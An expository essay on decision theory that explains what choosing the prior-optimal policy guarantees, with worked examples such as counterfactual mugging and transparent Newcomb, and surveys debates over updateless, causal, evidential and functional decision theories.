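# What choosing the best policy from the prior guarantees, and what it leaves open

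## What does it mean to choose a policy from the prior?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual advice is that the agent should update its beliefs on what it has observed, then take the action with the highest expected utility under the updated beliefs. This procedure, called conditionalize-then-maximize, chooses each action only when it is time to act. An agent could instead make a plan before observing anything. The plan would specify what to do in each situation the agent might meet. The agent would pick the plan with the highest expected utility under its starting beliefs, then follow it whatever it observes.

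In most everyday problems, the two ways of choosing lead to the same actions. The actions differ when something in the world responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

### Worlds, policies and policy value

A world, w, is a possible state of everything that matters to the problem, such as how a coin lands or whether it rains, except what the agent does. The prior, P, gives each world a probability, P(w), before the agent has observed anything its plan covers. An observation, o, is everything the agent has to go on when it acts, including its memories. A policy, π, assigns an action, π(o), to every observation the agent might make. It may also assign a lottery over actions, such as "pay with probability one half". U(w, π) is the utility the agent gets if w is the actual world and the agent follows π, averaged over any further chance involved.

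The policy value of π is then its expected utility under the prior:

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) U(w, π)

A policy with the highest policy value is prior-optimal. Much of the literature says "ex ante optimal" and means the same.

For example, a walker hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. There are four worlds: rain after a wet forecast (probability 0.3), rain after a fair forecast (0.1), a dry day after a wet forecast (0.1) and a dry day after a fair one (0.5). Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies. Always carrying has a policy value of 6, and so does never carrying. Carrying only after a wet forecast has a value of 0.4 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.4, and carrying only after a fair one has a value of 4.6.

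So the walker who chooses from the prior heeds the forecast. Writers call this kind of choice "updateless", which can obscure the fact that the agent responds to what it observes. It chose those responses using probabilities from before the observation.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case in which the two methods disagree is a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now comes to you, explains all this, and says that the coin landed tails. You had not heard of the arrangement before the toss, so you could not commit to a choice in advance, and you will never meet Omega again.

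Let utility equal dollars. There are two worlds, each with probability 0.5, and only one observation that calls for a choice, namely Omega's request.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is prior-optimal by a wide margin. Randomizing does not help if Omega rewards a policy in proportion to its chance of paying, because paying with probability r is then worth 4,950r, which is highest at r = 1.

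Conditionalize-then-maximize gives the opposite answer. You have learned that the coin landed tails, so your probability for heads drops to zero and the $10,000 drops out of the sum. Paying then loses $100, and refusing loses nothing. The arithmetic is correct in both calculations, and they disagree only because one gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.

### When the policy value splits by observation

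Why does the walker not run into the same trouble? Suppose that the agent makes exactly one observation in each world, and that the result in that world depends on the policy only through the action taken on that observation. Write u(w, a) for the utility of taking action a in world w. Grouping the worlds by what the agent observes in them gives

V(π) = Σ_o [ Σ_(w in which the agent observes o) P(w) u(w, π(o)) ]

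Each bracket contains a single piece of the policy, the action π(o), and no two brackets share a piece. The agent can therefore choose the best action for each observation separately, and those actions together make up a prior-optimal policy. Each bracket equals P(o) multiplied by the expected utility of π(o) under beliefs updated on o. P(o) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Under these conditions, conditionalize-then-maximize finds a prior-optimal policy without comparing policies.

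In the walker's case, the chance of rain after a wet forecast is 0.75, so carrying the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it is worth 2.5. Multiplied by the 0.4 probability of a wet forecast, these values become 2.4 and 1.0. After a fair forecast, the weighted values are 3.6 for carrying and 5.0 for leaving. Choosing the better action for each forecast gives a total of 2.4 + 5.0 = 7.4, as before. Choosing separately for each observation also takes much less work than comparing whole policies. With twenty possible observations and two actions, there are 1,048,576 policies but only twenty separate choices to make.

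Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives an example with many more observations. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The agent chooses the rule with the highest average total score over all possible orders of the balls, and it never explicitly updates. The best rule is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would state the same numbers. The agent acts ten times in each world, but V still splits because the total score is a sum with one term per draw and the predictions don't influence the draws.

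Utilities do not always add up this way. AlephNeil (2010) pointed out in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that an agent with several decisions to make can still rely on updated beliefs if it forgets nothing, faces only chance and its own moves, and is in a game that must end. It solves the last decision first and works backwards. These conditions hold in a large part of ordinary life, which agrees with the remark by Soares and Fallenstein (2015) in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy.

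### What a predictor changes

Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition in one place. In the heads world Omega never asks you for money, and yet your payoff there depends on what your policy assigns to being asked. Both halves of the sum now contain the same piece of the policy:

V(π) = 0.5 × (payoff on heads, given π(asked)) + 0.5 × (payoff on tails, given π(asked))

An agent that updates on the request considers only the tails half, so it ignores the $10,000 that its answer controls in the heads half. This is why U has to take the whole policy as its argument, not just the action the agent takes in w.

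Here, a predictor is any part of the world whose behaviour depends on what the agent would do, including in situations that never arise. AlephNeil illustrated this with a game tree. An ordinary single-player tree has nodes where the player moves and nodes where chance moves. A predictor adds nodes where the branch depends on the player's strategy for some situation, whether or not the player has acted on it yet. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a more general model, in which the world contains "dependants" whose behaviour is a mathematical function of the agent's policy. If the function returns the policy unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent, but the definition also allows much looser connections.

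Paying would be the best policy from the prior even if Omega predicted only slightly better than guesswork. The policy costs 0.5 × 100 = 50 in expectation, and it earns 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 multiplied by the increase it causes in the probability that Omega predicts payment. The expected earnings therefore exceed the cost if that probability rises by more than one percentage point.

The structure also doesn't need a supernatural being. In a card game from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice holds a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Suppose the two cards are equally probable and Alice loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob then gives to "high". If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob understands that she shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever it is. Showing low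 cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card leaves Bob at p = 1/2 and costs her 25 cents every time. Demski and Garrabrant treat the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, with Bob's understanding of how Alice plays in the role of Omega's prediction.

### Causal and evidential scoring

All of this assumes we know what would happen if the agent followed a given policy. Philosophers disagree about how to work that out, and their standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time.

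Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an act by what it would cause. To do this, it replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by the outcome one should expect after learning that it was done. An EDT agent takes only the closed box because one-boxers can expect $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000.

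In their usual form, both theories evaluate single acts after the agent has updated. In counterfactual mugging, an agent following either theory therefore refuses to pay, at least if it is certain that it is not part of Omega's simulation, because once the coin has landed tails, paying neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one.

One can also score whole policies in advance, either causally or evidentially, and the two scores can still disagree. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a Newcomb predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth. At any time after the birth, causal scoring favours the policy of taking both boxes, because a policy chosen then is too late to affect the prediction. Their own results use an evidential notion of ex ante optimality. "The best policy by the prior" is therefore not quite a complete description without an account of how policies connect to outcomes.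 A well-specified problem includes that account by fixing the outcome probabilities for every policy, along with the available policies, the prior, and the utilities.

### Updateless decision theory

The idea of choosing whole policies is older than Nesov's puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper in which Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem. The version that later writers mostly discuss grew out of posts on the web forum LessWrong. The *Timeline of decision theory* on the Timelines wiki dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009 and Dai's to 13 August of the same year. Dai asked what decision algorithm an AI with access to its own source code should use, and the answer became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT. The original version, UDT1, compared single outputs and could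 fail to coordinate with itself. In February 2010 Dai replaced it with UDT1.1, which compares whole policies.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, stated UDT1.1 compactly. The agent is an algorithm that receives an input and returns an output. An input-output map f says which output it would return for each possible input, so f is a policy. The world is a list of programs, and E is a list of execution histories, one for each program, so that E describes one complete way for everything to run. U(E) is the utility of things running that way. M(f, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm implemented f. The agent computes

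EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

for every available map, selects the map f* with the highest total, and on receiving input X returns f*(X). The input plays no part in the calculation. It serves only to look up the answer.

EU(f) is the same quantity as the policy value. Dai allowed the agent to care about several programs at once, and the weights U gives them can serve as the prior P(w). In counterfactual mugging, there would be one program for heads and one for tails, each with weight 0.5. For the map under which the agent pays, M assigns probability 1 to the pair of histories in which the heads program ends with a gain of 10,000 and the tails program with a loss of 100. The utility of that pair is 4,950.

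Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition". For every map, including those the agent will never implement, M has to supply a probability for each way the world might run. These probabilities must account for the behaviour of any other program that contains, copies or predicts the agent's algorithm, such as the routine inside Omega that forecasts the agent's answer. Dai did not explain how to build M. He wrote that handling uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem and assumed for the time being that the agent had a subroutine for it. McAllister adds that Dai also left open how much of the other programs' source code M can read. Nesov's problem avoids these difficulties because he stipulated that Omega predicts correctly, so anyone can fill in the values of M by hand.

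## What exactly is guaranteed, and why is it nearly a tautology?

The guarantee is that if the set of available policies is finite and non-empty, and each policy π has a real-number value V(π), then some available policy π* satisfies V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every available policy π.

The proof is just as short. A finite, non-empty list of real numbers has a largest member, and π* is any policy whose value is that number. This step assumes nothing about coins, predictors or rationality. An agent that computes V correctly and picks a policy with the highest value has chosen a prior-optimal policy by definition. The same proof works for updated beliefs, so an agent that updates has the same kind of guarantee for its actions.

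The guarantee depends more on the assumptions than on the proof. Because the list of policies is finite, it must contain a policy with the highest V. V can be a definite number only if the problem is well specified. π* is the best of the available policies, and a longer list may contain a better one.

A policy usually does well in some environments and badly in others, and without weights on the environments there is no single scale for ranking policies. A prior supplies those weights, which combine a policy's results into one number. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general problem of a learning agent as choosing a policy that earns the most reward in whichever environment from some class turns out to be the real one. The statement deliberately leaves open how to trade more reward in one environment against less in another, which a prior's weights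 settle.

### Problems with infinitely many policies

Suppose you hold a certificate that gives you 1 − 1/n units of utility if you cash it on day n, and nothing if you never cash it. There is no penalty for waiting. Policy n is to cash the certificate on day n, so its value is V = 1 − 1/n. Policy 1 has value 0, policy 2 has value 0.5, and policy 100 has value 0.99. Each policy is better than the one before, so there is no best policy.

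A weaker guarantee still holds. For any ε > 0, every policy with n ≥ 1/ε comes within ε of 1, so someone willing to fall short by 0.001 can cash the certificate on day 1,000. Whenever the policy values have a finite upper limit, some policy comes within ε of that limit. If the certificate paid n units on day n, the values would have no upper limit and this guarantee would not apply.

By a standard theorem of analysis, some policy attains the maximum value if two conditions hold. The first is that the set of policies is compact, which here means that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy in the set. The second is that V is upper semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of policies converges to π and their values approach some level, V(π) is at least that level. To prove the theorem, take a sequence of policies whose values approach the least upper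 bound of V. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some policy π*, and by upper semicontinuity, V(π*) is at least that bound, so π* attains the maximum. A finite set of policies always meets both conditions. The certificate example fails the second, because policies that cash the certificate later and later converge to the policy of never cashing it, whose value is 0, while their own values approach 1.

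Allowing lotteries can cause the same difficulty even in very small problems. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that may pay with any probability r between 0 and 1 has infinitely many policies. If Omega's reward is proportional to r, the best policy is r = 1. Suppose instead that on heads Omega gives the full $10,000 to anyone whose probability of paying is above zero. Then V is 5,000 − 50r for every positive r, and 0 for r = 0. Halving any positive r gives a higher value, so no policy is best. If Omega required a probability of at least 0.01, the best policy would be r = 0.01, with a value of $4,999.50.

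A best policy still exists when lotteries are allowed, as long as V varies continuously with the probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies finite games in which one player may forget what it knew earlier, or may face the same situation twice without being able to tell the occasions apart. A policy's expected utility in such a game is a polynomial in the probabilities the policy assigns to actions. The possible probabilities form a compact set, and polynomials are continuous, so a best policy always exists. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes the connection as an equivalence, because maximizing any polynomial over a set of this kind can also be expressed as such a game.

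One of their examples shows why it matters which policies are on the list. The player has three actions, L, C and R, in a situation that can come up twice in one play, and two actions, X and Y, in another situation. Write l, r and x for the probabilities of L, R and X. The policy value is then

V = 5·l·r·x + r·(1 − x)

A player restricted to definite actions cannot make both l and r positive, so the first term is zero and the best value is 1, from choosing R and Y. A player who can randomize gets 1.25 by setting l = r = 1/2 and x = 1. Each policy is the best of those its player can choose. Tewolde and colleagues note that in games like these, a player who forgets nothing never does strictly better by randomizing.

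They also show that knowing a best policy exists helps little. Deciding whether any policy in such a game reaches a given value is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. This holds even when the game has only one kind of situation and a tree three levels deep. In some games that are easy to write down, every best policy uses irrational probabilities.

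*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) points out that when a problem goes on forever, an optimal policy need not exist without a further condition, and that it is enough for the weights on future rewards to have a finite sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists sufficient conditions: rewards with fixed upper and lower bounds, finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and weights with a finite sum. These conditions are enough for a reason close to the theorem above. If two policies agree for the first k steps, their values can differ only by as much as the weights on later steps allow. When each day's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous day's, two policies that agree for 44 steps differ in value by less than 1% of the possible range. With finitely many actions and perceptions, there are only finitely many ways to behave over those 44 steps.

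With discounting, the certificate example has a best policy. If day n has weight 0.9ⁿ, cashing the certificate is worth 0.486 on day 3, 0.492 on day 4 and 0.472 on day 5, and day 4 is the best of all. But this argument assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent has already done. A predictor could instead read the agent's policy on day 1, find the day n on which the agent would cash the certificate, and immediately pay one unit with probability 1 − 1/n, or nothing if the agent would never cash it. The rewards are still bounded, but the payment comes on day 1 whatever n is, so discounting no longer penalizes a later day and there is again no best policy.

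Unbounded utilities cause a different problem, because they can make V infinite or undefined. Suppose a gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum is infinite. Adding a one-unit bonus leaves the sum infinite, so V cannot rank the gamble with the bonus above the gamble without it, even though the bonus is plainly worth having. If every second prize is instead a loss of the same size, the terms alternate between +1 and −1, and the sum does not converge. Bounding the utilities keeps V finite but does not guarantee that it has a maximum, as the certificate showed with utilities between 0 and 1.

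### What follows as cheaply

When a prior-optimal policy exists, it has several attractive properties that take only a line or two to derive. Conditionalize-then-maximize assigns an action to every observation, so it is a policy, and if that policy is available, its value cannot be higher than V(π*). According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that selects policies can always act as if it had conditioned on its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always imitate one that selects policies.

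An agent with a prior-optimal policy π* also has nothing to gain from precommitment, because binding itself in advance to another available policy π′ would give it V(π′), which is at most V(π*). Soares and Fallenstein give a case in which an agent that updates would want to bind itself. A researcher can predict how a trading system will behave, and can release a virus that will cost the system $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if sure that the system will pay, so a policy of paying loses $100 million and a policy of refusing loses nothing. Once the virus is out, however, a system that updates pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, and the researcher can predict this. Before the researcher makes any prediction, such a system would give up almost $100 million for a way to bind itself to refuse, while a system whose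 policy is already to refuse would pay nothing for one.

The result covers only commitments that change nothing except which policy the agent follows. If other people reward signing a contract, signing has its own value and belongs on the list of options as a separate entry.

Free information is harmless under a similar condition, which is that the world does not react to the agent having it. For every old policy, there is a new one that ignores the information and does what the old one did, with the same value. The best new policy is therefore at least as good as the best old one. The walker with the umbrella could get 6 without a forecast and 7.4 with one.

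The condition matters because people often react to what others know. Suppose a bookmaker lets you guess how a fair coin landed, and pays you $12 if you are right and takes $10 if you are wrong. Guessing blind is worth $1 on average. If you can see the coin and the bookmaker doesn't mind, the game is worth $12. But if the bookmaker refuses to deal with anyone who might have seen the coin, being able to see it lowers the value of your best policy from $1 to $0. Resolving to ignore what you see doesn't help, because the bookmaker reacts to the access itself.

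In counterfactual mugging, Omega reacts to the agent's policy and not to what the agent knows, so extra information cannot make the prior-optimal policy worth less. It can hurt an agent that updates. Suppose Omega asks an updating agent, without revealing the coin, whether it agrees to pay $100 if the coin landed tails. The agent agrees, and its policy is worth $4,950. If Omega reveals the coin before asking for the money, the same agent refuses on tails and its policy is worth nothing, so it would pay not to be told how the coin landed.

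The last of these properties concerns individual worlds. Suppose that every world has a probability above zero and that V is the weighted sum of the utilities in each world. Then no available policy does better than π* in one world and at least as well in all the others. If π′ did, then

V(π′) − V(π*) = Σ_w P(w) [U(w, π′) − U(w, π*)]

would contain at least one positive term and no negative ones. V(π′) would exceed V(π*), which is impossible. Economists call a policy with this property Pareto optimal.

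The guarantee has to exclude worlds with zero probability because they do not affect V. An agent certain that Omega's coin will land heads assigns the same value to paying $100 on tails as to paying $100 and burning another $50 on tails. Both policies are prior-optimal for that agent, though the second is worse on tails and no better on heads.

Pareto optimality is also a weak recommendation. In counterfactual mugging, paying and refusing are both Pareto optimal, since paying is better on heads and refusing is better on tails. In richer problems it may exclude no policies. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Roughly, if two policies respond differently to some history that both can reach, the class includes an environment that rewards only the first policy's response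 and another that rewards only the second's. Neither policy can then be at least as good as the other in every environment. Ranking policies across a class that large requires a prior.

### What does not follow

None of this says that the coin is fair. *Another attempt to explain UDT* is open about it: in its account of counterfactual mugging, the heads universe and the tails universe have equal weight by assumption. Let p be the prior probability of heads. Refusing is worth 0 whatever p is, and the value of paying is

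10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

This is positive exactly when p is greater than 100/10,100, or 1/101, which is slightly less than 1%.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of paying | Prior-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| 0.02 | $102 | Pay |
| 1/101 | $0 | Either |
| 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |

In the same situation, an agent with p = 0.5 pays and an agent with p = 0.005 refuses. Both fully satisfy the guarantee, because each follows the best policy by its own prior.

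A prior-optimal policy need not do well in the actual world. In Nesov's story the coin has landed tails, and the agent who pays ends up $100 poorer. With p = 0.02, paying is the best policy by the prior, yet it loses money 98 times out of 100. The policy need not do well in each branch either, because V adds the branches together and a large gain in one can make up for losses in the rest. Pareto optimality guarantees only that avoiding the loss on tails would mean giving up something on heads.

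There may also be more than one prior-optimal policy. At p = 1/101, paying, refusing and every lottery between them have the same value. Other ties don't depend on an exact value of p. If an observation never occurs in any world with positive probability, and no predictor takes it into account, the policy can assign any action to it without changing V.

Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. Suppose the agent has two actions and lives for m steps. Their prior in effect draws m random bits, with all strings equally likely, and swaps the two actions at every step where the bit is 1. Either action then leads to the same probabilities for everything the agent might perceive. Every policy has the same expected reward, so every policy is prior-optimal, and the guarantee holds without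 helping the agent choose. The prior still gives every computable environment some weight. Leike and Hutter admit that the construction is unnatural, since it relies on a computer whose shortest program is longer than the agent's life.

Finally, satisfying the guarantee is no evidence that the prior is accurate, because the proof works for any prior P. If Omega's coin really is fair, the agent with p = 0.005 gives up an average of $4,950 by refusing. By its own calculation, refusing saves an average of $49.50, and the arithmetic is correct. This becomes a practical problem when people with different priors have to agree on one policy.

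### Is the instruction the whole theory?

A guarantee this trivial suggests that there may not be much to updateless decision theory (UDT), and AlephNeil readily agrees in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*. In a one-player game, fixing the player's strategy gives a probability for each path through the game and a utility at the end of each path. UDT is simply the instruction to choose the strategy with the greatest expected utility. "Yes, that's all there is to it," AlephNeil writes. In the discussion, AlephNeil added that about a quarter of the motivation for writing the post was to see whether anyone would object.

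Wei Dai objected when another commenter took UDT to need a problem statement that already marks every place where the agent appears. He said his agent is supposed to know its own source code and to deal with copies and predictions of itself without having them pointed out, but added that his way of doing this had problems he did not know how to solve. In AlephNeil's game trees, by contrast, whoever draws the tree has already decided which parts of the world depend on the player's strategy.

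McAllister's formal statement of UDT1.1 requires only that M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", supply non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 for each policy. Suppose M wrongly gives probability 1 to Omega paying nothing on heads, even when the agent's policy is to pay. The agent then computes 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50 for paying and refuses, following the instruction exactly. A designer could make any policy come out best by choosing a suitable M, provided some histories have higher utility than others.

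Disagreements about the answer can therefore be entirely about how to set up the problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. AlephNeil observed that the natural tree looks like the one for Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the prediction. On that tree, not smoking is best. AlephNeil instead made the lesion a chance event unconnected to the strategy, arguing that the decision-maker should have full control of its own source code. Smoking is then best. One reader who otherwise liked the post said this reframing seemed like cheating. Each tree has a strategy that maximizes expected utility, so maximizing cannot settle which tree is right.

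Soares and Fallenstein likewise argue that finding the best decision is not trivial, even in theory. Maximizing expected utility means listing the actions, calculating the expected utility of each, and choosing the highest. This requires a value for what would happen under each action, but a deterministic program in a deterministic world will take only one. They conclude that maximizing expected utility does not determine the best action until one adds a method for constructing the hypothetical cases in which the program acts differently.

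AlephNeil is right about well-specified problems, where the specification already determines which policy is best by the prior. Dai's larger project is to design an agent that works out V for itself, which is harder than stating the instruction to choose the best policy.

Even a complete specification doesn't settle whether a value computed before the coin toss should govern a choice made after it. AlephNeil compares counterfactual mugging to a game in which you decide whether to push a button before learning how a coin landed. If you push it, you lose $100 on one side of the coin and gain $10,000 on the other. If you don't, nothing happens. The two problems have the same policies, probabilities and values, so the guarantee applies equally to both. But hardly anyone would hesitate to push the button, and many people would refuse to pay Omega. Someone who does both can accept every number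 in the calculation and still deny that it should govern a choice made after the toss.

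## Does the guarantee give a reason to follow the policy after learning more?

Someone who would push AlephNeil's button before the coin toss but refuse Omega afterward applies a different standard to each choice. The same conflict arises without a coin in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

Both boxes are now transparent. The small one holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in the large one if it predicted that you would take only the large box on seeing it full. Otherwise, it left the large box empty. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time, and anyone who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. You see that the large box is full.

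| Policy on seeing the large box full | Value by the prior | Value after seeing it full |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent that would leave the small box finds the large one full 99% of the time, so its policy has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that would take both finds it full only 1% of the time, so its policy has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But once an agent sees that the large box is full, it gets $1,000 more by taking both.

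The policy with the highest expected utility under the prior includes leaving the small box, but taking both boxes has the highest expected utility under the updated beliefs. The guarantee is equally trivial for both standards, so an agent who follows either one can truthfully say that it maximizes expected utility. An argument for one standard over the other needs a further premise, perhaps about what makes a choice rational or how an agent's choices at different times should fit together.

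### Following the policy is not ignoring the evidence

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raises an objection to the prior standard that would quickly settle this question if it worked. In his example, you start out believing that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you taste both and find that you prefer hummus. He argues that the avocado sandwich does best by your prior, yet you should obviously eat the hummus.

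Abram Demski replied in the discussion under the critique that the prior is used to score policies, and a policy can depend on what you taste, just as the walker's depended on the forecast. Eating whichever kind you turn out to prefer scores higher under the prior than always eating avocado. So if you taste both and prefer the hummus, the higher-scoring policy has you eat the hummus.

How much the prior-optimal policy responds to evidence depends on what the predictor does with that evidence. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give a variant of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands on one side, and pays you $100 if it lands on the other and you would have given the $10. Omega first lets you watch some practice tosses. Let q be the probability, given those tosses, that the coin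 lands on the side where Omega asks for $10.

If Omega considers only what you would do after the tosses you actually saw, paying is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive when q is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all land on the losing side, q is 11/12, so the best policy is to refuse. If Omega instead rewards you according to your overall chance of paying, across everything you might have seen, then paying after any run of tosses adds to your reward in all the winning cases, so the best policy is to pay no matter what the practice tosses showed. An agent that follows the prior-optimal policy therefore acts as if it had updated when the predictor also updates, and the dispute concerns only cases where the predictor does not.

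### Are the two standards answering different questions?

MacAskill offers a way to accept both calculations. Philosophers can evaluate many things besides acts, such as characters, motives, dispositions and sets of rules, which he calls "evaluative focal points". He also separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate is the criterion of winning, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and would do better with rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces.

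He proposes applying expected utility to every focal point separately. When the underlying theory is CDT, he calls the result global CDT. In the transparent boxes case, global CDT implies that taking both boxes is the right act and that being disposed to leave the small one is the right disposition. He thinks "rational irrationality" is a poor name for this, because the disposition is rational and the act it produces is irrational, so nothing is both.

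A related division separates theories of actions, policies and agents. A theory of actions ranks the things an agent can do now and treats the agent's inner workings as sealed off from the world. A theory of policies allows the world to respond to the agent's whole rule for acting. A theory of agents ranks physical designs, so it must also cover the program that computes the rule, along with its speed and memory. The best policy may be one that no buildable machine could compute. The guarantee is part of the theory of policies. If the three subjects are separate, the guarantee gives an engineer a reason to build an agent with a certain policy, but it doesn't settle what an agent already looking at a full box should take.

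This removes the formal conflict, but the person in front of the boxes still has to choose. MacAskill thinks that person should go by the value of the act, and he supports this with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each action would yield should take the action with the highest payoff.

MacAskill uses the principle against functional decision theory (FDT), which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed as a rival to CDT and EDT. FDT evaluates an option by what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm output that option. In MacAskill's example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left only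 if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this. You will never meet a predictor again. FDT recommends taking Left.

Suppose the predictor works by simulating you as you read the note. A policy of taking Left then kills you with probability 10⁻²⁴, while taking Right almost always costs you $100. Under the prior, Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than about $10²⁶. People accept far larger risks of death when they drive across town to save $100. But the person reading the note is no longer facing a tiny risk, and many readers find the recommendation to take Left absurd.

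Guaranteed Payoffs gives the answer they want, but it is just the updated standard applied to cases where updating leaves no uncertainty, so anyone who scores policies by the prior has already rejected it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a similar standoff in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks it would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, even if a policy of refusing would probably have prevented the blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares think paying would be irrational. Schwarz says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

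### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski has tried to find such a premise in the idea of a decision problem itself. In a reply to MacAskill, Demski argued that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of getting agents into it, which Demski calls the construction. The bomb problem includes a predictor with a stated error rate, so its construction covers the cases in which Left is empty. Demski holds that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction.

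A decision point is a state of belief together with a set of available actions. A decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an action. CDT and EDT need only the decision point, although CDT requires the beliefs to include causal information. A decision problem, in Demski's sense, is a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world. To produce that world, the function may run the procedure at several decision points, but it can't inspect the procedure's source code. In the transparent problem, it runs the procedure once for Omega's prediction and again when the agent reaches the boxes.

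With these definitions, we can ask whether a given agent could face a given problem. A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the procedure are correct when that same procedure makes the choices.

The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, against 10% of those without it. Then 69% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 3% of non-smokers. But in a population of CDT agents who enjoy smoking, everyone smokes, because smoking does no harm in this problem, so only 20% of smokers have the lesion. It would therefore be false to tell such an agent that the 69% figure applies to people who decide as it does. Demski thinks we shouldn't criticize a procedure for its behaviour in a problem that could never arise for it.

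The transparent-box problem passes the test because we can install any procedure in the agent and calculate what happens. Even if Omega never errs, the agent can be one that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full. That agent finds the large box empty, and it sees a full box only in Omega's prediction.

Whether that counts as fair depends on how we define calibration. The more permissive definition attaches an observation to each decision point and requires the agent's beliefs to match the problem's probabilities given that observation. This allows a predictor to run the agent as if it saw a full box, with beliefs that would be correct if the box were full, even when the box is empty. The stricter definition requires the agent's beliefs to match what is actually true across all runs of the procedure, including runs inside a prediction. An agent that seems to see a full box must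 then allow that it may be inside Omega's prediction.

The stricter definition helps the updating agent reach the prior-optimal action, because the agent updates on a more cautious description of what it sees. Leaving the small box gains about $1,000,000 if the agent is inside the prediction and cares about the money its real counterpart will get, and loses $1,000 if it is standing in front of the real boxes. It should therefore leave the small box if it thinks the chance of being in the prediction is more than about one in a thousand. Demski leans towards the permissive definition because it seems to cover more problems, but allows that the two might be equally general.

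If we accept the permissive definition and judge procedures by their average result in a problem, leaving the small box and paying Omega both win. But V is that same average over the worlds a problem can return, so this way of judging already contains the prior standard. Someone who agrees with MacAskill can accept all the definitions and reply that the average ranks procedures, when the question was about an act. Requiring calibration also faces an older objection. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, thought decision theory should be useful to people who are only partly rational, including people with mistaken beliefs about their own tendencies.

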